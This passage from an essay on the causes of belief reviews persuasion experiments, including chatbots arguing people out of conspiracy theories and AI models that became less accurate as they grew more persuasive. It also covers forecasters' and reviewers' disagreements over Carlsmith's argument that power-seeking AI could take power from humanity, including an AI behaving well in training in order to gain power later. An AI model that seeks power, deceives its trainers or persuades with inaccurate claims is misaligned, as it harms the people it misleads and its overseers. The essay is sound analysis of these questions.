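Among students who might have to take the exam, those who heard strong arguments agreed with the proposal about 1.1 units more than those who heard weak ones, and it hardly mattered who had made the proposal. Among students who would be gone before the exam, argument quality made a difference of only about 0.3 units, while the source of the proposal made a difference of about 0.7.

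The quality of an argument can cause agreement, but in this experiment it did so mainly among students who had a reason to think about the argument. Many of the others seem to have relied on the professor's authority. Nobody can say in general whether arguments or authority produce beliefs, because the same recording influenced different students in different ways.

Students who might have to sit the extra exam had an interest in opposing it, much as Martin has an interest in thinking that AI is safe. Yet the strong arguments persuaded these students more than anyone else. Their interest apparently made them listen more carefully rather than reject what they heard. However, an exam is a small stake compared with a slave owner's income, and a larger one might have had the opposite effect.

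Petty and colleagues used "strong" to mean persuasive, not sound. They picked the strong arguments from a set that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and the weak ones from a set that had prompted mostly objections, so it is unsurprising that the strong arguments did better overall. But choosing them this way did not guarantee that their advantage would shrink so much when the exam was ten years away. A strong argument in this sense may also be a bad one, since test scores at the other universities could have risen for some reason other than the exam.

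After the recording, the students listed the arguments they could remember. Those who remembered more were no more likely to agree with the proposal. This fits the distinction between having a reason and believing something because of it, as with the juror who ignored the fingerprints but could have listed them.

Chaiken (1980) had already found a similar pattern by varying the number of arguments and how likeable the speaker was. But Petty and colleagues pointed out that people can be impressed by a long list of arguments without assessing any of them, so they used eight arguments in every recording.

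### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI chatbot had substantially weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect had hardly faded two months later. Such beliefs look like a hard case for the view that reasons cause beliefs, because many psychologists have held that they meet an emotional or social need and that evidence therefore does little to change them.

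In *Just the Facts*, the same three psychologists (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) then tried to find out which part of the conversation changed people's beliefs. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their evidence for it. Each participant rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. A person who doubted the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave might learn that a rod along its top edge held it out.

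The first experiment had 1,290 participants. In the standard version, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. Most people still believed their theory, but about one in six of those who started above 50 ended below 50. In other versions, the researchers changed one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| They told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
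| They told the chatbot to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They told the chatbot not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without evidence, the chatbot still stated that the theory was false, but it relied on stories and analogies, or asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

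A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, included a comparison group who talked to the chatbot about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their confidence in their theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for people who discussed their theory, so a tendency to give less extreme answers the second time does not explain the whole fall. A single message that answered the person's own evidence lowered confidence by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

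This is about as close as psychologists have come to showing Ruth a mistake in the third step while leaving her friends and reading habits alone, but it is still not very close. A chatbot forbidden to use evidence also stops citing sources and giving exact figures, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they removed all of these together. Some people may have responded more to the appearance of precision than to the facts. The experiment could also easily have missed an effect of the other features smaller than six or seven points, a threshold that is more than half of the whole effect.

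The second experiment is also relevant to Bloor's interest in the social causes of belief. The researchers asked participants how many of the people close to them shared their theory. Even among the quarter who reported the most agreement from friends and family, confidence fell by about seven points more than in the comparison group. These people may well have picked up their theories from friends, but they still responded to evidence.

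Costello and colleagues also asked people in the first experiment to explain their reactions. Those whose confidence had fallen mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic, while those it had not persuaded often complained of bias or thin evidence. These answers are weak evidence on their own, because any of them could be a rationalization. The researchers had also asked the first group what they found persuasive in the chatbot's comments, which gave people little opening to mention other reasons, such as being tired of arguing. But the comparison between the different versions doesn't rely on what people said about themselves, and it supports the same conclusion.

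Another possibility is that people trusted the chatbot because it was a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. All talked to the same AI model, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no detectable difference. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and by about 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones.

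Two differences between the studies may explain why the Missouri students who had no stake in the exam responded differently. "AI" and "expert" are both labels that people might respect, and Boissin and colleagues did not tell anyone that the arguments came from a high-school class. Their participants were also discussing their own beliefs, which they probably cared about more than the Missouri students cared about an exam ten years away.

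*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that, in debates with GPT-4, an AI model, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But the researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so some people may have decided they were debating an AI because they had lost the argument.

### Persuading people with false claims

The chatbots in these experiments mostly argued against false theories, so the results don't show whether people respond to good evidence or to anything that looks like it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 AI models argued for positions on both the left and the right, across 707 political issues.

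For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. When they told it only to be as persuasive as it could, people moved towards its position by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to focus on facts and evidence, people moved 10.6 points. Telling it to recast the issue in terms of moral values worked less well than giving it no particular method.

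The researchers used another AI model to check 466,769 of the claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to focus on facts. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

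An argument with a false premise is unsound, so as these models became more persuasive, they also produced more unsound arguments. Someone who changed her mind about a tax because of an invented statistic still had an operative reason, as did the mathematicians who believed Kempe's flawed proof.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When they told one model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than before, though its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conversations, models that made more claims persuaded more people, but false claims gave them no extra advantage. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. The study doesn't show whether people would have changed their views more if every claim had been true.

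These effects also faded more than the effects on conspiracy theories. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the change produced by conversations with GPT-4o remained. Perhaps someone who has learned about the rod in the flag has a lasting answer to a particular doubt, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration. A change that fades can still have been a response to reasons, because people forget arguments and hear new ones. But a historian can't rely on a twenty-minute experiment to explain what someone believed for thirty years.

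Outside experiments, people also aren't usually paid to read arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. When a chatbot worked arguments on the subject into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks without their knowledge, the effect was small. People may not pay enough attention to an argument that comes up in a conversation about something else.

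People sometimes attend to an argument while on their guard against it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed randomly chosen people a general warning before they talked with a persuasive chatbot, and concluded that such warnings help people resist. But a warning made no detectable difference in conversations about conspiracy theories. The effect may depend on what the chatbot is arguing for, or how much evidence it has.

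### Forecasters who disagreed about AI

Studies of arguments about AI risk have involved far fewer people, and most were not randomized experiments. In the best-known, which began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament to encourage participants to explain their forecasts persuasively, in ways that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

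The explanations changed few minds. Karger and colleagues (2023) found "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament, as they reported in *Forecasting existential risks*. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent.

Both groups made these forecasts before ChatGPT, and both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the example of MATH, a test of mathematics problems, where the experts had given a probability of about 21 percent to the result AI achieved and the superforecasters about 9 percent. This counts somewhat in the experts' favour, but a better forecast of a test score is only weak evidence that their forecasts of extinction are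 also better.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Half were concerned experts and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing, talking to one another and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

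Arguments may influence what people believe about AI even though the participants barely changed their minds. Most of them had probably met the main arguments before. An argument that convinced someone in 2015 would not convince her again in 2023, although it might still be the reason she believes its conclusion. The participants also heard arguments from both sides, which may have partly cancelled out. And the organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so a less committed group might have changed their minds more.

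The project had no comparison group, so even the small changes are hard to interpret. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 was released. That is a good reason to be less worried, but they could have learned it from the news rather than from the project.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, and started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Ruth and Martin differ in much the same way. A follower of Bloor would want to know where each group had learned what to trust.

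The two groups were also closer than their figures for 2100 suggest. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being, the median forecasts were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could do such damage and whether it would kill nearly everyone.

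Small changes of mind are common when experts work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with people they disagreed with about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and roughly 41 percent said it was complicated.

### A talk at Harvard and a survey of experts

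People who have heard less about AI risk seem to change their views more when they hear arguments about it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In March 2026 he gave a short talk at Harvard, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the anonymous survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

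The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before changed their estimates the most. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. We would expect this if an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. But newcomers may also be easier to sway with a confident manner, just as a professor's name swayed the students who had no stake in the exam.

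The study also illustrates why surveying only people who have already heard an argument can mislead. The audience's average estimate was about 50 percent before Soares's talk and about 57 percent after it, so someone who saw only the second figure might have attributed the high estimate to the talk. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

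Even the six-point rise may not be due entirely to the arguments. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although Kestin and Soares kept the answers anonymous.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and randomly assigned each to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small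 to distinguish from chance and differed little between passages.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Groups this small could easily have hidden an effect as large as that of the conversation about basic income, so the result rules out little more than a dramatic effect of a few minutes' reading on people who already know the field.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. For example, 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term well or fairly well. He suggested that much scepticism may come from not having read the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

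That may be true, but a survey can't show it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in the subject, which they would probably not have joined if they thought the danger wasn't real. Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use this to argue that concern comes from not knowing how AI systems work, just as someone concerned about AI could use the same survey to attribute scepticism to ignorance of AI safety.

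A better experiment would apply the magazine editor's test to the argument that convinced Ruth. Researchers would give some people the original, others a version with a mistake in one step, and others an article on a different subject, then question them all again some months later. They could do the same with an argument that the danger is negligible, to find out how carefully people like Martin check the reasons on their own side.

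## Explaining belief and disbelief in AI risk by the same method

Ruth and Martin are invented, but real people have written down why they did or didn't accept an argument about AI. In April 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finished a long report on whether AI could permanently take power from humanity. His employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked a range of people to review it, and twelve of them let him publish their reasons and estimates.

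### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what gaining power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

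| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
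| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. The result depends heavily on the third premise, which draws on the idea of instrumental convergence. More power usually helps an agent get what it wants, whatever that is, so an AI with almost any badly chosen objective might try to gain power. Developers reward an AI for behaving well but don't directly control or understand its objectives. Carlsmith still gave the premise a probability of only 40 percent. He thought that testing would reveal many dangerous systems before anyone used them, and that training might fairly easily remove the tendency to seek power.

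He called these estimates unstable, and his low and high figures for the conclusion were about 0.1 percent and about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 percent, without explaining why it had changed. The six premises were the same in both years, so the quality of the argument can't by itself explain why he became more worried.

### Twelve reviewers

Carlsmith collected the reviews and a summary of the estimates in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives the reviewers' figures for the first, third and fifth premises and for the conclusion.

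| Reviewer | Premise 1 | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 95% | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
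| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | – | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Soares, who merged several of the premises, gave a final figure nearly four million times Thorstad's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called Carlsmith's report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and its estimate much too low. Garfinkel found the report clearer than almost anything else on the subject, and fair to both sides, but thought its estimate too high. They had read substantially the same text and both admired its rigour, so its rigour can't explain why one was convinced and the other wasn't.

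Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would be possible by 2070. But Carlsmith's estimate was 400 times Thorstad's for the third premise and 80 times Thorstad's for the fifth, a combined factor of 32,000. In 2021 Thorstad wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of that thesis, and that none of its leading defenders has established such a version. That he returned to the same objection years later is some evidence that it was his actual reason in 2021, though people can also repeat a rationalization for years.

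People can give a low estimate of AI risk and still take it seriously. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million amounts to calling the danger negligible, but Garfinkel's 1 in 250 doesn't, given what is at stake. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad list among its signatories a philosopher named David Wallace, presumably the reviewer who gave an estimate of 2 percent.

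Garfinkel remained unconvinced by Carlsmith's report, but he said that one part changed his views more than the rest. It discussed why people might use AI systems they know to be misaligned, meaning that the systems' objectives conflict with what people intend. One of Carlsmith's examples is a population of superintelligent chimpanzees that work well for anyone who offers the right incentives but want food and entertainment for themselves. Some people would employ them anyway because the profits would be so large, and the chimpanzees might gain a great deal of power without deceiving anybody. Garfinkel thought this example had changed his mind a little.

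The argument can therefore help explain why Garfinkel became more worried than he had been, but not why he was less worried than Soares. Nobody gave him a version with a flawed example, however, so we don't know whether the quality of the example made the difference.

### The same questions for Kokotajlo and Garfinkel

Kokotajlo thought catastrophe more likely than not, while Garfinkel thought it very unlikely, and both explained their views in some detail. Garfinkel was answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, in which the foundation asked reviewers whether each part of the report persuaded them and why. It didn't ask what they had believed beforehand, whom they trusted or what they stood to gain, so a sociologist has to look for this information in remarks the two men made for other purposes.

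Both were already familiar with the subject. Kokotajlo had already published an essay about what AI might do with a trillion times more computing power. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts of the report and talked to Carlsmith, and said that he would otherwise have changed his mind about more of it. But neither gave an estimate from before he encountered the argument, so we can't measure how much it changed either man's view.

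They gave similar probabilities, 90 and 80 percent, that people would have strong incentives to build powerful AI. They disagreed most about the third premise. Garfinkel imagined an AI whose trainers punish it for anything resembling violence and for using the one fire exit in the building. In a new building it remains peaceful but walks through the fire exits, because it has learned to avoid one particular door rather than fire exits in general. It isn't behaving as its trainers intended, but it isn't seeking power either. Garfinkel saw no reason to think such cases would be rare.

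Carlsmith called this a useful example and said that the possibility of training AI to dislike seeking power was one of his main sources of optimism. He worried that an AI that plans might behave well in training to gain power later. Garfinkel agreed that planning might make AI more dangerous, but said he was confused about how much.

Kokotajlo also thought that safe systems would be hard to build, but he disagreed with Garfinkel nearly as much about what would follow. He thought people might get no useful warning from smaller accidents, and he doubted that they would respond adequately if they did. He thought that once AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, it would almost certainly go on to take power from humanity.

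They also had different ways of judging what AI might do. Kokotajlo extended existing trends, asking what larger systems could do if they kept improving as earlier ones had. He argued that this method wouldn't have misled people in the past, because before about 2010 there were no such trends to extend. Garfinkel started with a simple case. A toy car can do far more with its engine on, but trainers could easily teach it to leave the engine off. He then asked why similar training would fail with a more capable machine, and found the usual answers unconvincing.

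Bloor would ask where they had learned to think this way. We know part of the answer for Garfinkel, who said that his idea of planning came roughly from Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. For him, a system plans only if it can improve its decisions by running through possibilities without further learning. The Go-playing program AlphaGo did this when it searched through possible moves. Without the search, it couldn't use extra time to improve its moves, so he didn't count it as planning. Kokotajlo replied that a large enough network might learn to do something similar internally.

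Garfinkel was also uneasy about the word "objective". He thought it led readers to imagine single-minded machines, when a person can have objectives and still spend most of the day playing video games. Carlsmith agreed that the choice of words matters. He wrote that world conquest seems like one odd possibility among many if one thinks about an AI's behaviour, but that seeking power seems more natural if one thinks about its objectives. This gives the finitists a real example, since the two men could know the same facts about a program and still disagree about whether it plans. But they could test by experiment whether the program makes better decisions when given more time.

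Kokotajlo argued that one should defer at least a little to people who are pessimistic about AI, but Garfinkel didn't say whose judgment he relied on. We also don't know what either thought he had to gain. Both had studied AI risk, which may have given them a stake in the subject being important, but a stake they shared can't explain why Kokotajlo put the risk at 65 percent and Garfinkel put it at 0.4 percent.

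Garfinkel wanted to know whether some models perform dramatically better when they have more time to think, because this would bear on his doubts about planning. Such models now exist. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts longer computation before answering among the four sources of progress that have kept working. If those doubts were among Garfinkel's operative reasons, this should have made him somewhat more worried, though it doesn't answer his point about fire exits. The closest equivalent in Kokotajlo's case is a discussion with Carlsmith about how soon powerful AI would arrive. They agreed that language models would probably keep improving along existing trends, at least for a while, as developers used more computing power. Kokotajlo concluded that they disagreed mainly about what this would lead to, including whether it would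 produce AI with the three features in Carlsmith's argument.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) was more explicit than either. He gave 0.5 percent because he expected competition to restrain a dangerous AI, as it restrains Amazon and China. He said his estimate could change substantially with research on whether many AI systems would deceive people in the same way for years, or whether one system would suddenly become far more capable than the rest. He later wrote one of the warnings about AI that Field gave to experts. We can't learn from his review what happened in between, but a historian could start by looking for changes in his view of those two possibilities.

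### Three ways to explain their beliefs

An admirer of Carlsmith's report might explain Kokotajlo's belief by saying its argument is sound. A more cautious explanation is that he found the argument persuasive by his own standards. A third is that he belongs to a community that worries about AI. The table compares the three explanations by the four demands that people have drawn from Bloor's principle.

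| Demand | "The argument is sound" | "He found it persuasive by his own standards" | "His community holds this view" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every belief has causes. | Only if soundness made a difference to him | Yes | Yes, if the community influenced him |
| The explainer's verdict on truth doesn't choose the kind of explanation. | Not as people usually use it | Yes | Yes, if the explainer asks about both sides' communities |
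| The explainer's verdict on rationality doesn't choose it either. | Not as people usually use it | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rational and irrational beliefs have the same types of cause. | No | Only if everyone believes for reasons | Only if communities explain every belief |

The soundness of Carlsmith's argument is a poor explanation because it can't account for both Kokotajlo's belief and Garfinkel's doubts. The argument was supposed to support an estimate of about 5 percent. Even if it did so perfectly, that also wouldn't explain why Kokotajlo gave a figure thirteen times as high.

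Standards can explain both men's estimates. Each man considered the premises, accepted some more readily than others, and relied on habits of thought he had learned. We can say all this without deciding whether AI is dangerous. But it explains little until we spell out the standards, and inferring them only from the estimates would be circular. Garfinkel's fire exits and textbook are useful because they are evidence of how he thinks that doesn't depend on his 0.4 percent estimate.

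The community explanation can also be even-handed, but it explains less of this disagreement. Carlsmith, Kokotajlo and Garfinkel all belonged to a fairly small group of people who wrote about AI risk and commented on one another's work. This helps explain why they took the subject seriously in 2021, when most people had never thought about it, but not why their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Dividing the group into optimists and pessimists would only restate the disagreement, just as calling the dissident bee researchers dissidents only restates theirs.

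None of the three explanations is guaranteed to meet the fourth demand. For example, if a reviewer had simply copied a friend's figures, the explanation by standards would be false of him, and a historian would have to say so whether or not the figures were reasonable.

### Debunking both sides

People often use the causes of a belief to discredit it. Carlsmith did this with his own views on AI risk when he wrote that the people he talked to most about it were "heavily selected" for being concerned, and that he expected this to affect his thinking in ways that had nothing to do with the truth.

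Carlsmith and his friends may have come together because they already thought alike, just as most members of a chess club probably liked chess before they joined. To show that his friends helped to cause his belief, one would need evidence that he would have thought differently in other company. His later revision is only suggestive. Seven of the first ten published reviewers gave estimates below his, and he then raised his own. He may have given more weight to his friends' opinions than to his critics', or AI may have been advancing faster than he had expected.

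Sceptics of AI risk have also chosen the people they associate with, and a debunker should ask the same questions about sceptics as about believers. An academic who thinks the danger is negligible may work among people who regard the whole subject as science fiction. A debunker who thinks this is enough to discredit him must also accept that Carlsmith's friends are enough to discredit Carlsmith, and one who requires evidence of influence must require it in both cases.

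Soares and others suspected that some estimates were low because dividing an argument into many premises makes its conclusion look less likely than it is. People don't like giving probabilities close to 100 percent, and six premises at 90 percent each give the conclusion a probability of only 53 percent. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones.

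Garfinkel's experience gives this some support. His answers came to 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to 2 percent, and he accepted that the method might have biased him. The method seems to have affected a believer as well. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44 percent, but he had these worries about the method and gave 65 percent. Since the account applies to people on both sides, it doesn't depend on first deciding who is right. Carlsmith took the worry seriously, but pointed out that using fewer premises has the opposite danger, because it can hide how many things must go wrong.

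Reluctance to give extreme probabilities doesn't explain Thorstad's estimate, since he gave 0.1 percent for one premise and 0.5 percent for another. A commenter on the reviews found his final figure ridiculous and recommended calibration training, which teaches people to be as confident as their record justifies. Thorstad may have been overconfident, but we can't tell from the size of the number. As another commenter replied, millions of things might happen, and people have to think most of them extremely unlikely. Soares was also very confident when he gave two figures of 95 percent, so anyone who wants to see Thorstad's record of predictions should want to see Soares's too.

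Sceptics have a poor recent record of predicting AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with the last eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. The probabilities that Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave for Carlsmith's first premise (10, 25 and 30 percent) now look low. But Todd underestimated progress too, although he had argued in March 2025 that AI might well match human abilities by 2030. The mistake was common, so it is weak evidence that some motive distorted a person's view of the danger.

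### A forecast that changed in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland now work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and regularly publishes revisions. The revisions give a historian a dated record of what the same people thought before and after they saw a piece of evidence. Carlsmith's reviews mostly lack such a record.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

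Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the boldest in the group.

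Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They named many influences but called METR's report the biggest.

People can be wrong about what changed their minds, but there is unusually good evidence that these forecasters were right. They had published a model of what they expected, and METR's estimate conflicted with it. They reran the model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, and got a median date of February 2027. When they also required a figure of 1.2 for May, the date moved later. Like entering other sums into a calculator, this shows that the model's output depended on the evidence, though the forecasters' own judgment might still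 have depended on other things. All three updates moved towards earlier dates, so they don't show that the forecasters would respond as readily to evidence of slower progress.

Social causes also contributed to the forecasters' revision. They hadn't measured Anthropic's progress themselves, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. They changed their forecast because they trusted METR, and a follower of Bloor could find out how METR had earned that trust.

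Other people read the same report and drew different conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) described several who also revised their forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. But he also found many sceptics. METR's report can explain why Lifland and colleagues thought differently in November than in August. To explain why they changed their minds and the sceptics didn't, one would again have to ask each side about its earlier beliefs, its standards and whom it trusted.

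A forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive is separate from a belief about whether it will be dangerous. Someone may expect it next year and think it will be perfectly safe. Lifland and colleagues think it would be dangerous because they believe companies are not on course to make such an AI pursue the goals people intend. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is working isn't direct evidence for that belief.

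METR's estimate bears most directly on the first premise of Carlsmith's argument. If that premise were certain and nothing else changed, his original estimate would rise from about 5 percent to about 8, Garfinkel's from 0.4 to about 1.4, and Thorstad's from 0.00002 to about 0.00003. Faster progress might also raise the third premise, since Carlsmith had assumed researchers would have up to fifty years to learn how to build safe systems. Anyone who attributes a person's growing fear of AI to the news of November 2026 therefore has to find out whether that person thought about how little time was left to make AI safe, or had already believed it would be dangerous whenever it came.
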